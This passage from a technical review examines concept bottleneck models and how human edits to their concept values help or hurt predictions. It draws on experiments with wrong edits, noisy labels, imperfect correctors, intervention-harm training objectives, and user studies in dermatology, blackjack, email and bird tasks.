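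Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues suggest that the "wrong" vector still carries useful information about the answer, and leave this to future work. In their appendix's comparison on the bird data, standard models often gained more from correct edits than the concept embedding model did, but the standard models' accuracy could drop quickly when the edits were wrong.

### Training a model to use help

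The 2023 paper trains a model to benefit more from correct edits. This *intervention-aware* model has the same pairs of vectors, but each training step also simulates a series of up to six corrections. Training penalizes a wrong answer after the series more than one before it, multiplying the penalty by 1.1 for each correction, or by about 1.8 for six. The model also learns to select the next concept to correct by imitating an oracle that picks the concept whose true value would most raise the probability of the right answer.

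The intervention-aware model works well when the edits are correct. After a random quarter of the concept groups were corrected, it correctly identified 88.5% of the birds, compared with 84.1% for the concept embedding model. Its accuracy rose to 94.1% when it selected the concepts to correct. On the faces, with all concepts corrected, its accuracy was 70.0%, compared with 48.1% for the concept embedding model.

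The same paper then tests deliberately wrong edits on the bird data, on a version of it with only a quarter of the concept groups, and on the face data. Accuracy fell drastically after only a handful of wrong edits. It fell further when the model chose which concepts to edit, as expected, since its selection rule favors the most influential concepts. Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues had predicted the drop because their training procedure assumes that every correction is true.

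A short calculation shows why it is hard to have both *receptiveness* (a large response to correct edits) and tolerance of wrong ones. Suppose an overseer is right about a concept with probability q, whether or not it is present, and her mistakes are independent of the model's. If she marks the concept as present, Bayes' rule gives

new odds of "present" = old odds × q / (1 − q)

If an overseer who is right 80% of the time marks a concept as present, the odds that it is present go up by a factor of 4. A model probability of 50% becomes 80%, but one of 10% becomes only 31%, so "absent" is still the better guess. If the overseer is always right, the new probability is 100% whatever the model had computed.

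Training with only correct edits rewards the model for responding as if q were 1. Training with some wrong edits would reward a weaker response when the image is strong evidence against the edit. But the model would then also reject some correct edits to its own confident mistakes, which are the edits an overseer would most want it to accept.

A standard model with a linear readout treats every value she enters as true. A designer can limit the harm from a wrong edit by giving the concept a smaller weight, but this reduces the benefit of correct edits in the same proportion. Concept embedding models can do somewhat better because evidence from the image survives the edit. Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues suggest extending their intervention-aware model with a way to correct errors, or accounting for how uncertain people are about their edits.

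### Wrong labels in the training data

An overseer can also make her mistakes earlier, when she labels the data from which the model learns. *An Analysis of Concept Bottleneck Models* simulates this by flipping each concept label with a fixed probability, independently of the others. With the same probability, it replaces each species label with a random other species. The main experiments use independent training and a linear readout, with these results on the birds:

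| Share of labels wrong | Concept accuracy | Species accuracy, no edits | Species accuracy, every concept corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 96.5% | 74.3% | 99.8% |
| 10% | 93.8% | 57.7% | 98.4% |
| 20% | 91.6% | 50.3% | 95.7% |
| 30% | 89.1% | 23.3% | 89.4% |
| 40% | 85.4% | 4.0% | 53.1% |

On AwA2, a set of photographs covering 50 kinds of animal and 85 concepts, accuracy fell less, from 86.5% with clean labels to 77.1% at 30% noise and 41.9% at 40%.

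The last column of the table shows accuracy after someone replaces every concept with its true value. The concept predictor then no longer matters, so any remaining error comes from the readout. At 30% noise, full correction raises accuracy from 23.3% to 89.4%, so most of the damage was in the concept predictor. At 40% noise, it raises accuracy to only 53.1%, which is lower than the clean model's accuracy without any corrections. At that noise level, even a perfect overseer can't repair the model by editing concepts, and someone would have to retrain the readout on better labels.

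At 40% noise, the model got 85% of the concepts right but identified the species of only 4% of the birds. Its errors were concentrated in about 23% of the concepts, which the paper calls *susceptible*. The model was right about these only 39.6% of the time, worse than a coin flip, and right about the others 98.6% of the time. For 189 of the 200 species, the five concepts with the most influence on the readout were all susceptible.

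Joint training seems to help the model name birds, since the jointly trained model still named 50.1% of them correctly at 40% noise. But its concept accuracy fell to 57.3%, close to chance for yes-or-no questions. Much of the information it uses to identify birds must therefore pass through concept values that no longer match their names. An overseer who enters the true value for a concept may then be changing something other than that concept.

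The paper also tests wrong edits to finished models by setting randomly chosen concepts to false values. A few of these errors reduced accuracy only slightly in models trained on clean labels, but even slight errors caused pronounced further losses in models trained on noisy labels. The paper shows both results only as curves. At 40% noise, the weights on informative concepts shrank, as one might expect when a readout learns from unreliable concepts. That might have made wrong edits less harmful, but irrelevant concepts gained large weights. The margins probably shrank too, so a smaller shift was enough to change the answer.

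Correct edits raise accuracy much more when the overseer is asked about the most uncertain concepts first. At 20% noise, ten such edits raised accuracy from 50.3% to 82.0%, while ten edits to randomly chosen concepts raised it to 62.1%. The paper tests only random wrong edits, so it doesn't show what happens when an overseer gets the uncertain concepts wrong. With a linear readout, starting with the uncertain concepts should limit the damage from each mistake, because a wrong edit moves the score less when the model was unsure than when it was confident and correct.

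#### Wrong concepts compared with wrong answers

*An Analysis of Concept Bottleneck Models* also compares noise in the concept labels with noise in the answers (the species labels). Wrong concept labels alone lowered accuracy almost as much as both kinds of noise together, while the model was fairly robust to wrong species labels. The paper attributes this robustness to the use of a single linear layer, which has too little capacity to memorize wrong answers. That would suggest that mistakes about concepts do more harm than mistakes about answers.

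However, the same noise level corrupts far more entries when it is applied to concepts than to answers. At 30%, concept noise flips about 34 of the 112 concepts per image, while answer noise corrupts at most one entry per image and leaves 70% of the images untouched. Concept noise would have to be about 0.27% to corrupt equally few entries, but the lowest nonzero level in the experiments is 10%.

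Random wrong answers also tend to cancel out. CUB has about 30 training images per species. At 30% noise, about 21 of them keep the right label and the other nine get labels scattered over the 199 other species, so the right label remains by far the most common. An overseer who always mistook one species for another would reduce the model's accuracy on those two species much more.

The comparison does fit cases in practice where an annotator has the same error rate for every box she fills in, because labeling concepts then gives her 112 chances to make a mistake instead of one. But the comparison gives little evidence about whether a single wrong concept is worse than a single wrong answer.

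Consistent mistakes can also leave accuracy fairly high. In another experiment, ChatGPT filled in the concepts for each species. Its annotations matched the human ones only 21.8% of the time, but a model trained on them correctly named 68.5% of the birds, 5.8 points fewer than with human labels. Since ChatGPT annotated whole species, its mistakes were presumably the same for every photograph of a species, and a model can still use consistently wrong descriptions to tell two species apart. But if an expert later entered the true wing color, the readout would receive a combination of concepts that was not in its training data.

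### An overseer who is right 80% of the time

In the experiments on finished models so far, every edit was either right or deliberately wrong. *Measuring What Matters* includes an overseer who is usually right. It uses pictures of invented robots, which are either "Glorps" or "Drents" depending on features such as head shape, foot shape and whether they have knees. Because the researchers wrote the rule, they know the true value of every concept. The pictures are only 32 pixels wide, and the model's guesses about knees are no better than chance.

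There are three simulated correctors:

- a perfect one, which enters the true value
- an "expert", which is right 80% of the time on every concept
- a language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, which answers a question about each concept from a sharper picture, 224 pixels wide, and is also right about 80% of the time overall

A correction takes place only if the model's own probabilities imply at least a one-in-five chance, roughly, that it would change the answer. The standard model used seven concepts from the true rule and was right about 84.5% of robots before any edits. Its accuracy afterwards was:

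| Concepts corrected per robot | Perfect | Expert | Language model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 1 | 91.8% | 88.6% | 83.9% |
| Up to 3 | 91.8% | 86.6% | 83.5% |
| All 7 | 92.0% | 86.0% | 83.6% |

More editing by the expert made things worse, as the override condition predicts. The concept that most often needs correction is knees, where an expert who is right 80% of the time is much more accurate than a detector that guesses. Further edits presumably fall on concepts that the detector already gets right more than 80% of the time. An overseer like this should correct only the one or two concepts she can judge better than the model.

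The language model was about as accurate as the expert overall, but its edits slightly lowered the standard model's accuracy. Its mistakes were concentrated on knees, where it was right only half the time. When the researchers replaced only its answers about knees with the expert's, accuracy with one correction rose from 83.9% to 88.5%. Replacing the expert's answers about knees with the language model's lowered accuracy from 88.6% to 84.0%. An overseer's average accuracy is therefore a poor guide to how useful her corrections will be, since their usefulness depends heavily on which answers she gets wrong.

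The benchmark tests three other designs in the same way: a concept embedding model, a probabilistic model that represents each concept as a distribution, and an energy-based model that learns to detect concepts and predict the answer together. The table compares them when the correctors set all seven concepts. The last two columns are calculated from the benchmark's figures, assuming that accuracy falls linearly as the overseer's error rate rises.

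| Model | No edits | Perfect | Expert | Points lost per point of overseer error | Error rate at which edits stop helping |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 84.5% | 92.0% | 86.0% | 0.30 | 25% |
| Concept embedding | 84.2% | 89.2% | 84.6% | 0.23 | 22% |
| Probabilistic | 86.8% | 90.2% | 84.3% | 0.30 | 12% |
| Energy-based | 87.3% | 91.0% | 85.4% | 0.28 | 13% |

The concept embedding model has the gentlest slope, which fits the 2022 result. Some of the difference may come from the selection rule, which can pick different robots for each design. Yet edits to the standard model keep helping up to a slightly higher error rate than edits to the concept embedding model, because correct edits improve the standard model more. For the probabilistic and energy-based models, edits from an expert who is wrong 20% of the time already do more harm than good.

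Of the four models, only the energy-based one was deliberately trained with some false concept values. The researchers flipped 20% of the concepts in 20% of its training examples, or about 4% of all entries. This didn't give it a clearly gentler slope, though 4% is far below the expert's error rate.

Other results from the benchmark show that concept embeddings can carry extra information, but a readout may not be able to use it to make up for an overseer's mistake. In one test, the robots had types of feet that no listed concept covered. A simple classifier trained on such robots could still recover the foot shape from the embeddings with 99% accuracy, but the model's own readout made little use of this information.

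#### When every corrector lowers accuracy

The largest losses in accuracy came from models whose concepts a machine had chosen or labeled. With twelve concepts written by a language model, the standard design classified 72.7% of robots correctly before any edits. Editing every concept lowered accuracy to 64.1% with the perfect corrector, 55.4% with the expert and 41.1% with the language model. Glorps and Drents are equally common under the rule, so 41.1% is worse than the 50% expected from guessing.

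The perfect corrector lost 8.6 points even though its values were all correct, mostly because replacing a concept's score also removes leaked information. This problem affects correct edits in general. The language model's mistakes caused the further loss of 23 points. These mistakes were also extreme, because an edit in this model moves a concept's score to the 5th or 95th percentile of its training values.

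Overall accuracy can also hide a bad corrector's mistakes. In a version of the task where 87.5% of robots are Glorps, the standard model's accuracy rose from 83.9% to 97.3% with the perfect corrector, 90.6% with the expert and 87.5% with the language model. Answering "Glorp" every time would also score 87.5%. Under this rule, a robot is a Drent only if it has an open mouth, flat feet and knees. If the language model gets mouths and feet right but guesses about knees, it will miss half the Drents and call an equal number of Glorps Drents, which again gives 87.5%. A hospital looking for a rare disease would need to know how many cases it had missed, which can't be determined from overall accuracy alone.

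The benchmark's second task, checking Sudoku boards, includes only a human checker who makes no mistakes. A board is valid only if all 27 rows, columns and blocks are valid, so one misjudgment is enough to reject a valid board. A person who checked all 27, with an independent 1% chance of misjudging each, would reject about 24% of valid boards (1 − 0.99²⁷). Asking the person to check only a few uncertain rows, columns or blocks would reduce that risk.

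### Corrections that spread

The wrong edits discussed so far each affected one image. The memory that Steinmann and colleagues built would spread a wrong edit to similar images. They simulated it only with correct edits, but the way it selects images for reusing an edit suggests what would happen with wrong ones.

The system reuses an edit when a new image is within a threshold distance of the stored one. Steinmann and colleagues make the threshold as large as possible without letting the reused edits lower accuracy on labeled data. This raised accuracy from 68.6% to 74.9% on a task where the model had to classify misleadingly colored digits as odd or even.

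In the experiments, the memory holds images that the model got wrong. The model is usually wrong about new images close to these as well (it was right about only 5% of the matched birds), so reusing an edit can rarely make a correct answer wrong. But if an overseer wrongly edits an image that the model got right, the memory stores a false edit in a region where the model is probably right about most images, and each reuse could make a correct answer wrong. The threshold doesn't protect against this because it was set using true edits, and it is probably too loose for a memory that contains some false ones.

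The test behind the threshold could still help find bad edits. A hospital with some reliably labeled X-rays could apply each stored edit to the X-rays it matches and delete any edit that turned right answers into wrong ones. This would work only for edits that match enough labeled X-rays, so a bad edit about a rare condition might remain.

One edit can also change several concepts in the same image. In the bird experiments, a correction covers a whole group of mutually exclusive concepts. If the overseer says that a bird has white wings, the system also sets "brown wings" and the other wing colors to absent. This saves her work, but if the wings are really brown, her mistake makes both the white and brown entries false. The wrong edits to birds in the 2022 and 2023 papers were group edits, so "a handful" of errors there can mean many more false concept values.

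*Concept realignment* extends this to concepts that merely tend to occur together. The overseer corrects one concept, and a statistical model of the concepts then revises the others to fit. If two concept scores follow a joint normal distribution, for instance, changing the first from its predicted value ĉ₁ to c₁′ changes the best estimate of the second by

ρ × (σ₂ / σ₁) × (c₁′ − ĉ₁)

where ρ is the correlation between them and σ₁ and σ₂ are their standard deviations. The formula contains nothing about whether c₁′ is true. The more an edit contradicts the model, the more it changes the other concepts, and false edits often contradict the model strongly.

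Realignment can undo the protection that redundancy gives. In a majority readout with three present concepts, wrongly clearing one leaves the other two in place, and the answer stays right. If realignment then pushes a second concept below the halfway point, the overseer's single mistake becomes two errors in the same direction, and the answer changes. None of the wrong-edit experiments above tests realignment. *An Analysis of Concept Bottleneck Models* includes a stochastic concept bottleneck model, which learns how concepts vary together and can use this to adjust other concepts after a correction. With 40% of the training labels wrong, its concept accuracy fell from 94.6% to 62.1%, but the paper didn't report wrong edits to the trained model.

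Realignment does have one advantage for a mistaken overseer, if the system shows her which other concepts it has revised. A radiologist who marks one bone spur as absent and sees three others disappear from the display has a reason to look at the X-ray again.

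## Correct edits that make the answer worse

False concept values caused most of the harm in the experiments so far, but true values can also cause harm. In the robot benchmark, a corrector who never made a mistake still lowered one model's accuracy by 8.6 points. *Multimodal Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) describes a milder case. For each photograph, the researchers raised the score of every concept that the labels listed as present. The edits fixed 61% of the wrong answers but made 10% of the right ones wrong, so accuracy on the CUB birds rose from 76.5% to 83.2%. In 1,000 photographs, that is about 143 answers fixed and 76 made wrong, although every edit agreed with the labels.

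An overseer therefore can't easily tell from the results whether her edits were right. Suppose one in ten of her edits is false, and a false edit spoils a right answer 30% of the time (an invented figure), compared with 10% for a true edit. When an edit spoils a right answer, the chance that it was false rises from 10% to 25%, which still leaves a 75% chance that she was right about the concept. A better answer is also weak evidence that the edit was right, because a false value can happen to cancel an error elsewhere in the model.

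### Errors that cancel

In the invented knee readout (weights 1.2 and 0.9, threshold 1.5), suppose the model underestimates the spur and overestimates the narrowing:

| | Spur | Narrowing | Score | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True values | 1 | 0.5 | 1.65 | Severe |
| Model's values | 0.7 | 0.9 | 1.65 | Severe |
| Narrowing corrected | 0.7 | 0.5 | 1.29 | Not severe |
| Both corrected | 1 | 0.5 | 1.65 | Severe |

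The model's two errors cancel, so its diagnosis is right. If the radiologist corrects only the narrowing, the diagnosis becomes wrong and stays wrong until she also corrects the spur. If she instead changes her mind about the narrowing and wrongly raises it to 0.8, the score becomes 1.56 and the diagnosis is right again.

The same problem occurs in systems built from several models. *Fixes That Fail* (Wu, Guo and colleagues, 2021) shows that improving one model can make the whole system worse, even after engineers retrain the models that depend on it. In one illustration, two models make opposite errors, and improving one of them makes the system worse. Concept interventions have less protection against this because nobody retrains the readout after each edit.

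### When the missing information has no name

In the table, the radiologist can repair the damage by correcting everything, but she couldn't if the other error were in a part of the model she can't edit.

Such parts exist because concept lists are usually incomplete. *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (Espinosa Zarlenga, 2026) gives the example of a model that has to recognize reptiles but has no concept for scales. Labeling more concepts is expensive, and it is hard to know in advance which ones a task will need. *A Closer Look at the Intervention Procedure of Concept Bottleneck Models* (Shin, Jo and colleagues, 2023) tested the effect of missing concepts using artificial data. Correcting every concept reduced the error to zero when the list was complete, but when half of the concepts were hidden, correcting all the others left an error of about 13%.

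A model with an incomplete list of concepts can still be accurate if the missing information reaches the readout another way. The information can leak into the concept values, or designers can add a side channel of unlabeled numbers, as in the hybrid model from 2022. Espinosa Zarlenga argues that real tasks often need some leakage, and that leakage can be *benign*, meaning that the model stays accurate and still improves when someone corrects its concepts.

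A correct edit can make the answer worse when the readout has learned to use the predicted concepts and the side channel together, including the errors that usually coincide in them. If an overseer replaces one concept with its true value, the side channel still holds the numbers it computed from the image. The readout then receives a combination that may never have appeared in training, so its answer may not be sensible. This can happen even when the list of concepts is complete, if the overseer corrects one concept and leaves a closely related one unchanged.

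On SkinCon, a set of photographs of skin disease with 22 usable concepts, Shin and colleagues found that correcting concepts increased the error in classifying lesions as benign or malignant. This happened with both sequential and joint training, whichever concepts they corrected first. They suspect that the list of concepts is too short and that the edits removed leaked information. Koh and colleagues found that correct edits were less effective with a linear readout than with more complex ones, although the models were about equally accurate before the edits.

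### What the theorem proves

Verghese, Soelistyo and colleagues (2026), in *Harmful Partial Interventions and Benign Leakage in Concept-based Models*, give this problem a formal definition. If R(S) is the model's average loss after someone sets the concepts in S to their true values, the *intervention harm* of correcting S is

η(S) = R(S) − R(∅)

where R(∅) is the average loss with no corrections. The correction is harmful if η(S) is positive. It is a *full* correction if S contains every listed concept and a *partial* one if S leaves some out. Partial corrections are the normal case, since nobody will check hundreds of concepts for every image. Because η is an average, a correction can count as safe and still spoil many individual answers.

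Earlier work proposed two conditions for benign leakage. *Sufficiency* means that the side channel holds everything the image reveals about the answer beyond the concepts. *Localisation* means that the information about each concept sits in that concept's own number. Verghese and colleagues prove that a correct edit can do arbitrarily large harm even when a model meets the localisation condition exactly and comes arbitrarily close to sufficiency.

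Their proof constructs a model in which this happens. In knee terms, let the true severity be

severity = spur + 3 × cartilage loss

where both findings are 0 or 1 and cartilage loss is not on the concept list. The side channel holds a single number z, which is 0 if cartilage loss has the same value as the model's *predicted* spur and 1 if it differs. The readout works out the cartilage loss by comparing z with the spur value.

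Take a knee with a spur and no cartilage loss, so the true severity is 1:

1. The model misses the spur and predicts 0. Cartilage loss is also 0, so z is 0.
2. The readout sees a spur value of 0 and "same", infers no cartilage loss, and gives a severity of 0. It is off by 1.
3. The radiologist correctly sets the spur to 1. The side channel still holds "same".
4. The readout now infers that cartilage loss is 1 as well and gives a severity of 4. It is off by 3.

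The model's cartilage estimate was correct only because z was computed from the same mistaken spur value. If the model gets the spur wrong in 10% of knees, correcting the spur value every time raises the average squared error from 0.1 to 0.9.

In the theorem's construction, the harm grows as the hidden finding gets more weight, and the side channel comes closer to sufficiency as spur errors become rarer. At a 10% error rate, the side channel lacks almost half of the information about the cartilage, and at 1% it lacks about 8%. The most extreme cases therefore combine rare errors with a hidden finding of very large weight. The theorem shows that the two conditions are not a guarantee, but it doesn't show that ordinary training produces such a side channel. Espinosa Zarlenga had also made benign leakage depend on training the model to keep its loss low when every concept has its true value.

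### Training against harm

That training objective covers only full corrections. Verghese and colleagues add a *monotonic* objective for the steps in between. During training, the program picks a random set S of concepts that already have their true values, then corrects one more concept, i. The penalty is the average of

max(0, loss after correcting S and i − loss after correcting S)

so the model pays whenever one more true value makes its answer worse. The penalty can change the side channel and the readout but not the concept predictions, since the model could otherwise lower it by predicting the concepts less accurately.

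The first test used artificial data with five listed concepts and between two and fifteen hidden ones. Without either objective, 84% of the possible orders for correcting the concepts included a harmful stage. Harm became more common as the hidden concepts mattered more to the answer.

The bird experiment used models trained on 80 different lists of 50 concepts, with the concepts corrected in 512 random orders. It measured log loss, the negative natural logarithm of the probability that a model gives to the right answer. A rise of 0.01 means that this probability falls by about 1%. With ordinary training, correcting all 50 concepts raised the average loss by 0.0198. With training for full correction, it lowered the loss by 0.0019, but 91.2% of the orders still passed through a harmful stage. Adding the monotonic objective cut that share to 51.4% and reduced the largest partial harm from 0.0054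 to 0.0004. Accuracy before any edits was 78.2% without the monotonic objective and 78.1% with it.

The harms are smaller than the shares of harmful stages might suggest. A stage counts as harmful if it raises the average loss by more than a hundred-millionth, and the largest partial harm, an increase of 0.0054, lowers the probability of the right species by only about half a percent.

### Less harm and less help

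Lai, Yue and colleagues (2026), in *When Lower Harm Misleads*, re-examined this result a month later. They point out that a model can reduce harm by hardly responding to corrections at all. They therefore split the changes in loss in two. For each corrected case, let Δ be the loss after the correction minus the loss before it. Then

- harm H is the average of max(0, Δ)
- useful gain G is the average of max(0, −Δ)
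- loss after correction = loss before correction + H − G

Suppose two models both start with a loss of 0.50. The first has a harm of 0.04 and a gain of 0.12, so it ends at 0.42. The second barely responds to corrections, with a harm of 0.01 and a gain of 0.04, so it ends at 0.47. Ranking them by harm alone would favor the second model, even though its final loss is higher. A worse starting loss can also mislead, because a third model that starts at 0.55 and ends at 0.42 seems to benefit more from corrections than the first, though its final answers are no better.

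Even an ideal model can't avoid some harm from correct edits. Lai and colleagues show that if a model computes exact probabilities both before and after it receives a true concept value, the correction never raises its average loss. It can still raise the loss in particular cases. In breast ultrasound, for instance, an oval shape is more common in benign lesions. If a malignant lesion is oval, correcting its shape to "oval" lowers the probability the model gives to the right diagnosis. Penalizing every such rise in loss would therefore also penalize the model for reasoning correctly from misleading evidence.

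#### Breast ultrasound

Lai and colleagues used three collections of breast ultrasound images in which specialists had recorded six features of each lesion, such as its shape and margin. They trained one kind of model to have a low average loss over the possible sets of corrections and another to have a low worst-case loss. To compare only the responses to corrections, they applied both models' responses to the average-case model's starting predictions.

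Seven combinations of training collections and three test collections gave 21 comparisons. In all 21, the worst-case model did less harm but lost even more useful gain, so its loss after correction was higher. These are the results when the training and test images came from the same collection:

| Collection | Harm removed | Gain lost | Extra loss after correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Private250 | 0.008 | 0.017 | 0.009 |
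| BUSI647 | 0.020 | 0.039 | 0.019 |
| BUS-BRA | 0.039 | 0.073 | 0.034 |

In another test, they corrected two features per case and chose the model for either low harm or low loss. On BUS-BRA with a linear readout, choosing for low harm prevented right diagnoses from becoming wrong in 0.7% of all cases, but it also left more wrong diagnoses unrepaired (2.6% of all cases).

The 21 comparisons share images and models, so they are much weaker evidence than 21 separate experiments. The models were also poor at recognizing the features. On BUS-BRA, they did worse on every feature than always guessing the most common value. Where the average-case model already had almost 90% of the features right, the difference in loss after correction was too small to distinguish from zero. The result on a held-out set of 146 cases was in the same direction but also inconclusive.

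#### The birds again

Lai and colleagues then repeated the bird experiment with 80 new concept lists. The monotonic objective lowered the largest partial harm in all 80. It also raised the loss in all 80, before, during and after correction, by about 0.011. (Adjusting the models' overall confidence reduced this to about 0.005.)

Most of the extra loss was there before anyone corrected a concept. On the corrections that did the most harm, the objective reduced the measured harm by 0.0042 because it made the starting point worse by 0.0111 and the corrected answers worse by only 0.0069.

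They also froze the starting predictions, so that the objective could change only the response to corrections. With the objective, 8.5% of the harm and 9.3% of the useful gain remained, which is close to shrinking every response by the same factor. When they rescaled the responses so that models with and without the objective did equal harm on validation images, the two were practically indistinguishable in average harm, gain and loss on single corrections.

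#### Where the two papers differ

Both papers find that true corrections can make answers worse. Lai and colleagues also reproduce the main effect of the monotonic objective: it reduced the share of orders with a harmful stage by 39.5 percentage points, compared with 39.9 in the original. The papers disagree about how the objective affects the model. Verghese and colleagues conclude that it makes partial corrections safer while preserving performance, which they measure by accuracy. Accuracy counts only the top answer, so it can stay the same while the right answer becomes slightly less probable. Lai and colleagues measure that probability and find that the objective lowers it.

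The reply is more convincing for an overseer who wants better answers, because such an overseer cares about the loss after correction. But the objective does more than shrink the response. When Lai and colleagues scaled down an ordinary model's response to match its largest partial harm, 61% of the orders still had a harmful stage, compared with 45% under the objective. The effect on loss also depends on how heavily training weights the objective. At one to three percent of the original weight, the loss after partial corrections did not measurably change, but the objective achieved only 10% to 28% of the original harm reduction.

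### "Not visible" is not "absent"

An overseer can also turn an accurate observation into a false edit. If a bird's wings are hidden behind a branch, an annotator can truthfully report that she sees no black wings. Researchers commonly record hidden concepts as 0, the same value they use for "absent".

Shin and colleagues tested the practice of setting a concept to 0 when the relevant part of the bird is out of sight, using photographs for which the model had already predicted every concept correctly. The edits should have changed nothing, but the error kept rising as they edited more concepts and ended at more than seven times its original level. The multiple is large partly because a model with every concept right presumably makes few errors to begin with. In their example, setting "black wings" to 0 because the wings are out of sight removes evidence that the bird is a black tern, which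 has black wings. They recommend leaving such concepts unedited, which requires an interface with a "can't tell" option.

Researchers using CUB often take a majority vote on each concept for a species and treat the results as the true values for every photograph of that species. Most black terns in the data have black underparts but some have white ones, and the vote records black for all of them. An overseer who truthfully enters "white" for a tern with white underparts can make the model's answer wrong.

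When Shin and colleagues skipped the vote that gives every photograph of a species the same concept values, and used the values recorded for each photograph, correcting random or uncertain concepts no longer reduced the error. Even when they started with the model's largest concept errors, the corrections made the answers worse after about ten edits. The near-perfect accuracy that some bird models reach after full correction therefore depends partly on values that describe the species rather than the bird in the photograph.

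### The audit with wrong edits

Both papers on intervention harm use only true values in their edits, so neither tests a mistaken overseer. We can only infer what their measures would show for false edits.

The equation for the loss after correction holds by definition, so it applies to false edits too, but harm and gain would mean something different. Harm would be the damage done by the overseer's mistakes. Gain would come from luck, as when the false narrowing value led to the correct diagnosis, so a low gain would no longer count against a model.

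When a concept is yes-or-no, the readout is linear and there are two possible answers, correct and incorrect edits push the score in opposite directions. So if the correct edit would help, the incorrect one would do harm. The same trade-off appeared with intervention-aware training. *Concept Labels Are Not Enough* (2025) reports it from another experiment with incorrect edits, where models whose answers depended more on the editable concepts gained more from correct edits and lost more from incorrect ones.

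A muted response, which wastes the help of an overseer who is always right, would then offer some insurance against one who isn't. The ultrasound figures show how much insurance it would have to provide. On BUS-BRA, the worst-case model's response costs an extra 0.034 in loss when the edits are true. Suppose that a share e of the sets of edits is entirely false and the rest entirely true. The worst-case model then comes out ahead only if a false set costs it less than it costs the average-case model, by at least

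0.034 × (1 − e) / e

At an error rate of 10%, the muted response would have to reduce the harm from each false set by about 0.31 to be worthwhile, which is more than the average-case model's entire useful gain from true edits (0.22). The required reduction falls to 0.14 at a 20% error rate and 0.034 at 50%. The muted response would therefore probably not be worthwhile with a careful overseer, but it might be with a careless one.

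A worse starting prediction gives no such protection, because it also raises the loss on cases that nobody edits. To separate these effects, an experiment would have to apply both true and false edits to the same images and report the harm and gain from each kind separately. If it pooled the results, a model that ignores its overseer could look the same as one that improves with her true edits and gets worse with her false ones.

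## Studies of people making the edits

Most simulated overseers make their mistakes at random, but real people choose which concepts to edit, have doubts, and sometimes change a value just to see what happens. Few researchers have had people make the edits, and none of them asked participants to enter false values, so the wrong edits in these studies are the participants' own mistakes.

### Skin lesions and blackjack

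*The Impact of Concept Explanations and Interventions on Human-Machine Collaboration* (Furby, Cunnington and colleagues, 2025) reports two studies in which people worked alongside a concept bottleneck model. In the first, 12 doctors, consultants and trainees with expertise in dermatology each diagnosed ten skin lesions as melanoma or seborrhoeic keratosis, a harmless growth. In the second, 104 people, mostly university staff and students, played blackjack while a model suggested moves.

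All the clinicians and 52 of the players had a slider for each concept, running from 0 (absent) to 1 (present). Moving a slider immediately updated the model's answer. The clinicians could edit 22 medical terms, such as "plaque" and "scale", and the players could edit facts about the cards, such as the dealer's first card. Half the players had an accurate model, which got 98.9% of moves right in testing, and half had an inaccurate one, which got 81.3% right.

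Only 7 of the 12 clinicians and 23 of the 52 players used the sliders. Furby and colleagues counted an edit as correcting an error if the person moved the slider once, to within 0.1 of either end. They counted all other edits as exploring.

| Group | Edits | Correcting | Exploring | Changed the model's answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clinicians | 93 | 48 | 45 | 14 |
| Players, accurate model | 84 | 11 | 73 | 13 |
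| Players, inaccurate model | 159 | 72 | 87 | 16 |

This is a rough way to tell the two apart. For example, a clinician who sets "scale" to 0.8 because she is 80% sure of it counts as exploring. Most edits didn't change the answer, presumably because they were smaller than the margin.

#### Better concepts without better answers

The clinicians' edits generally maintained or improved the accuracy of the concept values, but the model's diagnoses mostly didn't improve. Its diagnostic accuracy changed little with one to three edits, and further edits tended to lower it. Furby and colleagues conclude that the model and the clinicians rely on different concepts.

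The clinicians may not be to blame for this. The images came from SkinCon, a dataset on which Shin and colleagues found that even correct edits made a model's diagnoses worse.

The edits also did not bring the model closer to the clinicians' own diagnoses. On the images they edited, the clinicians' diagnosis matched the model's first answer 65.6% of the time and its final answer just as often. Over all ten images, the clinicians were more accurate than the model, at 78% compared with 70%.

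The players with the inaccurate model were the exception, because their edits maintained or raised its accuracy. This model had learned from a deck in which aces and sevens had a different design, so it misread some ordinary cards. Anyone who can read a playing card can correct such errors. In testing, only 3.6% of the model's concept values were wrong but 18.7% of its moves were, so correcting a few concepts could fix many moves. The accurate model had 99.8% of its concepts right, so nearly any change made a concept less accurate, including changes people made out of curiosity.

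The players' own moves followed the same pattern. Among players who had sliders but no heat maps of the image, those who edited the inaccurate model chose the right move 84.3% of the time, compared with 75.7% for those who left it alone. With the accurate model, editors did slightly worse than non-editors (83.8% versus 86.6%). Each model's group had about 13 people in total, and the pooled difference between editors and non-editors was not statistically significant.

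People also chose whether to edit, which makes the results hard to interpret. Clinicians agreed with the model on 81.8% of the images they left unedited, well above its 70% accuracy. Furby and colleagues interpret this as evidence that editing protects against overtrust, but clinicians may just have used the sliders when they already doubted the diagnosis. The clinicians also had no patient histories, and none worked without the sliders for comparison.

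### On-off switches

In *Are Concept Bottleneck Models Effective as Decision-Support Systems?*, Bogani, Debole and colleagues (2026) ran a much larger test, with 705 lay participants. Some judged whether emails were legitimate or fraudulent, and others sorted photographs of two species of sparrow. Each person judged ten items, and the model was wrong about two of them. Participants worked without the model, saw only its answer, saw its answer with six concepts, or saw its answer with six concepts they could switch on and off.

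| Accuracy of people's final answers | Emails | Birds |
|---|---|---|
| No model | 76% | 73% |
| Model's answer only | 81% | 79% |
| Answer and concepts | 83% | 82% |
| Answer and editable concepts | 83% | 83% |

Being able to edit the concepts added almost nothing to seeing them. About a third of the people who had switches never used them (36% for emails and 35% for birds). Excluding these people raises accuracy with editable concepts on the birds to 86%, significantly above the 79% for people who saw only the answer. Bogani and colleagues acknowledge that the people who chose to edit may have been more motivated, but argue that this can't fully explain the rise, since the same exclusion made no comparable difference for emails. This argument is weak, because effort may matter more on an unfamiliar task.

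The study also recorded which concepts people changed. They edited 22% of the wrong email concepts and 9% of the right ones. For birds, the figures were 33% and 5%. Since a switch has only two positions, editing a right concept makes it wrong. If e is the share of concepts that the model has wrong, editing makes the email concepts more accurate overall only if

0.22 × e > 0.09 × (1 − e)

which means that e has to be above 29%. For birds, it has to be above 13%. Suppose the model gets one of the six concepts wrong on each item. In 100 emails, people would then fix 22 concepts and spoil 45, whereas in 100 bird photographs they would fix 33 and spoil 25. (This assumes that they left their edits in place. Some of the "spoiled" email concepts may also have been right, since language models wrote the reference labels.)

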